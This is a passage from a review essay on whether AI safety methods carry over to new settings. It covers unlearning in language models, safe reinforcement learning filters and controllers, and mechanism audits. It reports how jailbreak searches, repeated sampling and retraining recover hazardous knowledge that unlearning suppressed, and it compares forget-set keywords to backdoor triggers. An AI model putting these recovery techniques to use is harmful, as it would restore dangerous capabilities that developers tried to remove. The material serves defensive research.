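If a model reacts to keywords, those keywords should also lower its accuracy on harmless questions. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, replaced one wrong answer in general-knowledge questions from MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. Accuracy relative to the original model fell by 19% for RMU, and by 23% on average for RMU and two variants, even though an irrelevant option should, if anything, make a question easier. Six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO, lost 43% on average.

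Accuracy also tended to fall further when the researchers trained RMU with a larger $c$, as expected if the disturbance itself causes the drop. Huu-Tien and colleagues compare forget-set words to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The process resembles conditionalization in inoculation prompting, except that the trigger causes the disturbance instead of the unwanted behaviour. These results show that RMU makes models react to particular words, but they can't show whether the models retain the knowledge.

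As a remedy, Huu-Tien and colleagues add small random noise to the retain-set targets during training, which makes the model less sensitive to single words. This recovered about a third of the accuracy lost with RMU and over 80% of the accuracy lost with each of the two variants. They say that it doesn't erase the knowledge either.

### When suppression may be enough

Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that people use through a company's service, where users see only the output. The company can also apply unlearning after a customer has fine-tuned the model, so the customer cannot undo it later. One of RMU's creators made the same point in reply to the 2024 note, but wondered whether to call RMU unlearning or a robust form of refusal. Approved researchers could still use the original model under strict rules. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) generalizes this idea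 by matching levels of forgetting to levels of access, and reserves "true forgetting" for removal that withstands someone who has the model's parameters.

For a controlled service, the suppression needs to hold against prompts. Li and colleagues reported that an automated search for jailbreaks failed against RMU even after 2,500 steps, though it succeeded against the original model in under 50. But they tried only one prompt per subject. Pal and colleagues used a stronger version of the attack on RMU's biology model and raised its accuracy from 30.5% to 52.3%, which is 64% of the way back to the original model's accuracy.

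Asking the same question repeatedly may also defeat suppression. Reisizadeh and colleagues made models forget facts about fictitious authors, then scored the leakage across 64 sampled answers to each question. The model trained with RMU scored 96.7, above the original model's 84.3, even though its score for single answers had fallen from 26.7 to 17.4. The higher score might reflect chance matches from more varied answers, but the result still gives little reassurance. Suppression can make misuse harder in a controlled service, but that doesn't show that a jailbreak couldn't recover the knowledge.

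### Unlearning that resists retraining

Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, so suppression is a much weaker defence there. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the weakness to the directions in which unlearning moves the hidden states. A few *dominant components*, the directions along which hidden states vary most from text to text, absorb most of the change. Retraining reverses changes in these directions quickly, often by more than 90%. In their simplified theory, the share reversed after $T$ steps is

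$$1 - e^{-k\sigma^2 T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction and $k$ is a constant. If $kT = 1$, a direction with a variance of 3 recovers by 95% and one with a variance of 0.1 by about 10%. As with parameter distance in fine-tuning, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

*Minor component unlearning* (MCU) subtracts the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes training towards the other directions. Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes part of each layer's output unlike the original. They also tested CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient. After unlearning, they retrained each model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%, chosen to share little information with the 80%. The cells show accuracy on cybersecurity questions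 before and after retraining. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Additions | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% → 54.6% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
| CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| Both | 31.7% → 43.3% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

Retraining almost completely reversed plain RMU, and MCU alone barely helped. The full factorial design makes it possible to separate the effects of CIR and MCU. For MLP Breaking, CIR lowers accuracy after retraining by 19.5 points on average, and MCU lowers it by 4.7. MCU's smaller effect does seem to come from its stated mechanism. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of random directions instead, accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

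MCU treats the average hidden state as a separate direction to remove, and this step matters more than the explanation suggests. In biology, the combined method reached 26.4% after retraining when it included this step and 35.4% when it didn't, while CIR alone reached 29.7%. Xiao and colleagues did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains the model against probes designed to read the forgotten material. It lowered leakage on news articles after retraining, but only matched NPO on the fictitious authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim perfect forgetting on that task in their introduction, but the leakage score in their table is 13.0, down from 26.7.

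### Removing statistical dependence

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, replace RMU's random target with a goal closer to forgetting. A model can recite a memorized text only if its hidden states carry information about the next token. Their method, PINT, therefore minimizes HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent, between the final hidden states and the next tokens of the forget set. They prove that

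$$\text{share of tokens predicted} - \text{share expected from guessing} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

where $C$ depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change between similar hidden states. With $C = 2$, cutting HSIC from 0.04 to 0.0025 lowers the limit on memorized tokens from 40% to 10%. Training could in principle raise $C$ and cancel the gain, but that didn't happen in their experiments.

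RMU's target also removes dependence, because identical hidden states carry no information about the next token, but it destroys all the other information in them too. To test this difference, Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then had it forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on those occupations close to guessing. Accuracy on the same people's majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even after extra tuning, and only to 97% with PINT.

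PINT also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, cutting accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% while lowering general knowledge by 0.2 points. The strongest evidence of removal comes from a test that doesn't rely on the model's answers. The researchers added random noise to some training examples, then checked statistically whether the model still contained a trace of that noise after unlearning. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's performance on ordinary text, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

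PINT acts only on the last layer, so information could survive in earlier ones. Shkabrii and colleagues checked every layer with a linear probe, which recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. But RMU had also done well against a linear probe before a stronger probe recovered much more. None of these tests shows whether retraining would bring the knowledge back, and Shkabrii and colleagues warn that passing current benchmarks doesn't prove information is unrecoverable.

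## What the findings mean for trust and for new settings

A developer who adopts a published safety method usually applies it to a model, robot or dataset that its inventors never tested. The cases so far suggest an argument about how much to trust the method there:

1. Tests support a method in the settings where researchers ran them.
2. The method's explanation is the usual reason to expect it to work in other settings.
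3. If the explanation is wrong, that reason disappears.
4. Confidence in the method should therefore follow the component that does the work.

### How well the argument holds

Tests can mislead even in the setting where researchers ran them. Models trained with inoculation prompts often looked safe until researchers restored the training prompt. Results can also change when researchers repeat an experiment. In *SafeExplorer*, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, trained with one version of a method, fell an average of 73 times across five training runs and an average of 243 times across a separate ten. The first premise therefore holds only for tests that measure the right thing over enough runs.

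A record of success in varied settings is also a good reason to expect a method to work elsewhere, and the second premise leaves it out. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried, so early stopping would be a sensible choice for a new dataset even if nobody knew why classifiers overfit. Explanations matter most when the record is short, or when a failed test in the new setting could hurt someone.

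Refuting the explanation for a safety method removes a reason to trust it without giving a reason to expect it to fail. Suppose a developer is 80% sure of an explanation. She thinks the method has a 90% chance of working on her robot if the explanation is right and a 50% chance if it's wrong, which makes 82% overall. If an audit refutes the explanation, her estimate should fall to 50%. If the audit also identifies the component that makes the method work, and her robot has everything that component requires, her estimate could rise above 82%.

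A component works only under certain conditions. CPO's recovery rule, for example, suits only a robot that can survive violating a constraint. Confidence in a safety method should therefore depend on both its working component and whether the setting meets that component's conditions.

### Extrapolation in medicine

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem in biology and medicine, where researchers test a substance on animals to learn what it would do to people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Daniel Steel describes a circularity that seems to make such inferences impossible. Researchers can rely on the animal only if they know that it resembles people in the relevant ways, but if they knew that much about people, they wouldn't need the animal. Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with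 people only at the stages where the two are likely to differ.

One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive form that damages DNA. Mice neutralize this form quickly, but rats and people are much less able to, so rats are the better guide to the danger for people.

An engineer can compare two robots in the same way, but she'll examine the wrong stage if she is wrong about the mechanism. If she believes that CPO's special update keeps a robot safe, she'll check how accurately she can estimate costs near the limit. She'll also check whether the new robot can get back to safety after crossing the limit if she knows that much of the robot's safety comes from recovery.

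Doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane explained its effect on pain and inflammation only in 1971. A treatment with a plausible mechanism can also do harm. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients given either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

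Philosophers of medicine disagree about such cases. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause requires evidence of a mechanism as well as statistical evidence. In 2013, Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson questioned the use of mechanisms to extrapolate findings to new settings, because knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and a mechanism can behave differently outside the laboratory.

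Medicine shows that a well-tested method can be worth using even if nobody can explain it. But drugs have advantages that safety methods usually lack. A factory puts the same active ingredient in every tablet, while an engineer who rewrites a training program can leave out the part that matters without noticing. Drug companies also run large trials, and regulators keep watching for harm afterwards. Even so, extrapolating from past use sometimes goes wrong. Aspirin had been in use for decades when studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections. Knowing how aspirin relieves pain would not have let doctors predict this.

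### A controller that takes over from the learner

Controllers that override an unsafe learner are a good test of the argument because researchers can switch them off and see what protection remains. *SafeExplorer* covers three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The main policy learns to move using PPO. When the robot's height and tilt leave a safe region around its normal upright pose, a pretrained controller takes over and tries to bring it back. The safe region starts small and widens during training, giving the main policy more freedom.

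The method's stated mechanism is a correction to the policy gradient. PPO assumes that the main policy chose every action, but here the controller chose some of them. The method leaves the controller's steps out of the sum:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t \,:\, s_t \in \text{safe region}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) R\right]$$

$R$ is the total reward for the whole run, including reward earned under the controller. The sum can omit the controller's steps because changing the main policy's parameters $\theta$ doesn't change how the controller acts in a given situation.

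The method also includes a formula for the value of a situation in which the controller takes over. If the recovery succeeds after $k$ steps, the value is $\gamma^k$ times the value of the situation where the main policy resumes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if a 20-step recovery ends in a situation worth 300, the situation where it began is worth about 245. The method also trains the main policy to imitate the controller, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

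Training with PPO led to 255 times as many falls as the full method on HalfCheetah, 43 times as many on Ant and 21 times as many on Go1. PPO had no controller, so these figures combine the effects of the controller and the new training method. The researchers also tested intermediate versions, all with the controller and the widening safe region. The table shows the average number of falls in training.

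| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a controller | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Controller with an uncorrected update | 165 | 4,505 | 2,844 |
| Controller's steps left out | 306 | 50,011 | 972 |
| Value formula added | 73 | 35,481 | 926 |
| Imitation added (full method) | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The method in the second row is a minimal baseline. It prevented 96%, 90% and 88% as many falls as the full method. It also earned more reward than the full method on HalfCheetah and Go1, but only half as much on Ant. The full method's extra parts still cut the remaining falls by factors of about 11, 5 and 3.

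Leaving out the controller's steps, the correction that gives the paper its title, did not reduce falls by itself on HalfCheetah or Ant, and on Ant falls rose elevenfold. But the correction seems to be essential once the method includes imitation. In another experiment, the researchers removed only the correction from a version with correction and imitation but no value formula, and falls on Go1 rose from 626 to 102,435. The table can't show this interaction because it adds the parts in only one order.

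Widening the safe region has a surprisingly large effect, although the researchers call it a supporting mechanism and say that the method's correctness rests on the corrected gradient. When they kept the region at a constant size on HalfCheetah, the full method averaged between 1,400 and 5,038 falls, depending on the size, instead of 15. On Go1, one constant size did better than the widening region, with 390 falls instead of 830 and almost the same reward. A developer with a new robot would therefore have to test the widening too.

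### What remains when the controller is off

The researchers also tested the main policies with the controller switched off. The table compares them with PPO.

| Robot | Falls, PPO | Falls, *SafeExplorer* | Reward, PPO | Reward, *SafeExplorer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 232 | 52 | 3,525 | 4,585 |
| Ant | 939 | 90 | 299 | 3,124 |
| Go1 | 1,113 | 912 | 3,555 | 4,821 |

The reduction in falls shrinks from 255-fold to about 4-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 10-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 1.2-fold on Go1. The two sets of ratios aren't strictly comparable, because these policies came from runs with different safe-region sizes. The fall counts are also cumulative. The highest for any method, 974 on Ant and 1,951 on Go1, almost equal the number of training updates, so the counts may include tests of unfinished policies.

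Another set of runs used the same safe regions as the main experiment. Near the end of training, with the controller off, HalfCheetah almost never fell, Ant fell in about 12% of episodes, and Go1 fell in about 39%. Go1 also lost 11% of its reward. HalfCheetah and Ant had learned to stay upright largely on their own, but Go1 still depended on the controller, so removing it after training would give up much of the protection.

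With the controller off, the minimal baseline fell 44 times on HalfCheetah, about as often as the full method. On Ant it fell 460 times, five times as often as the full method. The full method's extra parts therefore taught the main policy on Ant something that the controller alone did not, perhaps because Ant's controller is unreliable and the policy benefits more from avoiding danger.

Training the controllers also caused 168 falls for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. Counting these falls against a single training run lowers the reductions to 21-fold, 2.0-fold and 2.8-fold. A developer can spread the falls over many runs by reusing the controller, or avoid damage by training it in simulation.

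### Correcting the learner's actions

How a method records the controller's interventions can matter as much as the controller. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to estimate the risk of a future violation and another to recover from danger. The recovery policy takes over when the main policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is too high. The main policy's training data then records the action it proposed instead of the one the robot carried out, so that it learns what happens when it makes that proposal.

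Without this relabelling, a simulated robot arm rarely managed to lift a block from among others. Training the two safety networks on examples of violations before the task was also critical, but updating them during the task mattered much less.

*SafeExplorer* used the same relabelling in PPO, with its own controller. Ant then fell 51,987 times, more often than with no controller at all. The paper attributes this to a vicious circle in which the unreliable controller keeps failing and the main policy never learns to avoid danger by itself. It also argues that relabelling generally biases updates like PPO's. That is doubtful, because outside the safe region the controller ignores the main policy's proposal, so the proposal can't affect what happens next. In the earlier thermostat example, "on" and "off" are equally likely and have gradient factors of +0.5 and −0.5. If both lead to the same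 score, the two pushes cancel on average. In an ideal policy gradient, relabelled steps therefore add noise but no bias. The noise could still contribute to the failure on Ant, as could PPO's reuse of each batch for several steps. The experiment left out Recovery RL's risk estimate and original learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that Recovery RL itself would fail on Ant.

Some filters correct one action at a time by substituting the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why a policy behind such a filter can stay unsafe. Suppose a motor command is safe up to 1. The filter turns commands of 1.5 and 5 into 1, and both earn the same reward, so the learner has no incentive to prefer the smaller one. A penalty on the size of the correction restores the difference:

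$$\text{reward} - w\,(\text{proposed action} - \text{executed action})^2$$

With $w = 1$, the penalties are 0.25 and 16. For A2C, one of the two learning algorithms in the study, penalties helped considerably on two tasks and slightly on a third. On the fourth, navigating around obstacles, they made performance slightly worse. The best safe route in that task passes close to the unsafe areas, which makes it hard to choose a suitable penalty.

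A lack of violations in a filtered system is therefore good evidence that the filter works, but poor evidence that the policy behind it would be safe on its own. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a *perfect filter* can provide all the safety while the learning algorithm only maximises reward. They define an action as safe if the system can still avoid failure forever afterwards. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. With such a filter, no learning algorithm can cause a failure during training. The best policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, also earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

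Oh and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Markgraf and colleagues' findings. The theorem describes the best policy that learning could reach, and Markgraf and colleagues show why a real learner may not reach it.

The theorem assumes that training starts in a safe state, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the finished policy keeps the same filter. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action to check that the car could still stop safely, and it had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. The second relied on a learned estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner. Even with its perfect record, the first filter depends on the setting. It works because a stationary car is safe in these tasks, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

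### Copying the whole recipe

It is often sensible for a developer to copy every part of a method without asking how it works, since a complete copy must include the part that makes it work. The standard PPO code, for example, works well for people who have never heard of its code-level optimizations. But even an exactly copied part can stop working in a new setting.

*SafeExplorer* reports this problem with a fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D. The paper first measured the robot's distance from the upright pose by combining height and tilt without rescaling them, much as it had for HalfCheetah and Go1. When Walker2D collapsed straight down, this distance reached only about 0.55. The safe region soon grew larger than that, and the controller could no longer respond to such a collapse. With the widest setting, this happened about 6% of the way through training.

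Across these runs, 61% of the falls came in episodes where the controller never acted. The better of two controllers could rescue the robot 97% of the time when it took over. Even so, the robot fell between 33,003 and 35,477 times, not much below PPO's 37,954.

The researchers then rescaled height and tilt so that both kinds of fall would cross the edge of the safe region. With the same controller and the tightest setting, falls dropped to 9,634, about a quarter of PPO's, and reward was 25% lower than PPO's. Two weaker controllers, with rescue rates of 72% and 58%, caused about three times as many falls as using no controller. These failures could not have been predicted from the theorem about the corrected gradient, because it holds for any safe region and any controller, good or bad.

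### When a full explanation is out of reach

Neural networks may also be too complicated for anyone to explain completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

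If these teams can't fully explain a network, an ordinary developer certainly can't. But Lindsey also attributes the change to urgent needs, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and people want investigations into the causes of recent misbehaviour. These investigations have a narrower goal than explaining a whole network, and so does a mechanism audit. The auditor needs to know which part of a method reduces harm and when it stops doing so.

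The Walker2D experiments show that it is possible to predict which controller will help in training without explaining how its network keeps a robot upright. The researchers collected 200 situations from which the robot would usually fall and counted how often each controller saved it. This rescue rate predicted which controller would help, while the reward each controller had earned in its own training did not.

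The same approach is harder to use with unlearning or inoculation prompting, because these methods work through a change spread across a network, and nobody has a comparable measure of that change. Partial explanations of these methods therefore leave more doubt, and developers have to rely more on direct tests in the new setting.

### Checks before using a method elsewhere

The most direct check is to rerun the minimal baseline in the new setting. For a new robot, a developer would train PPO alone, PPO with the controller and an uncorrected update, and the full method, with equal tuning and several runs of each. If the baseline does as well as the full method, the developer can drop the extra parts. For a KL penalty, the baseline is a run without the penalty that stops at the same divergence, since Gao and colleagues found no advantage over early stopping when they varied the penalty. Developers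 should run the comparison in a simulator if a weak baseline could cause real damage.

Once the method is in use, the developer should monitor the working component as well as the harm it is meant to prevent. Counting interventions isn't enough. Late in training, the controller had almost stopped acting on HalfCheetah and Ant because the robots stayed in the safe region. It had also almost stopped acting in most of the early Walker2D runs, but there the robot was still falling and the trigger had failed. Counting the falls in which the controller never acted distinguishes the two cases. Falls during a recovery suggest instead that the controller is too weak or takes over too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already active when most violations occurred.

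The working component also has to stay in place when someone rewrites the code. A programmer could easily delete the line that leaves out the controller's steps, or treat a stopping time or a low learning rate as a matter of convenience. To guard against this, the developer can save a set of dangerous situations and rerun them after every change. The developer should also switch the component off and confirm that the test then fails. Otherwise the test may pass even when the component is gone.

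A developer should rely on a formal guarantee only for what it covers. CPO's bound covers its exact updates but not its recovery steps. The theorem in *SafeExplorer* covers the direction of the gradient, not the number of falls, and Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a filter that is right every time. If a filter is right on 99.9% of steps and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error in 63% of 1,000-step episodes. Most of those errors may be harmless, but the theorem no longer rules out an accident.
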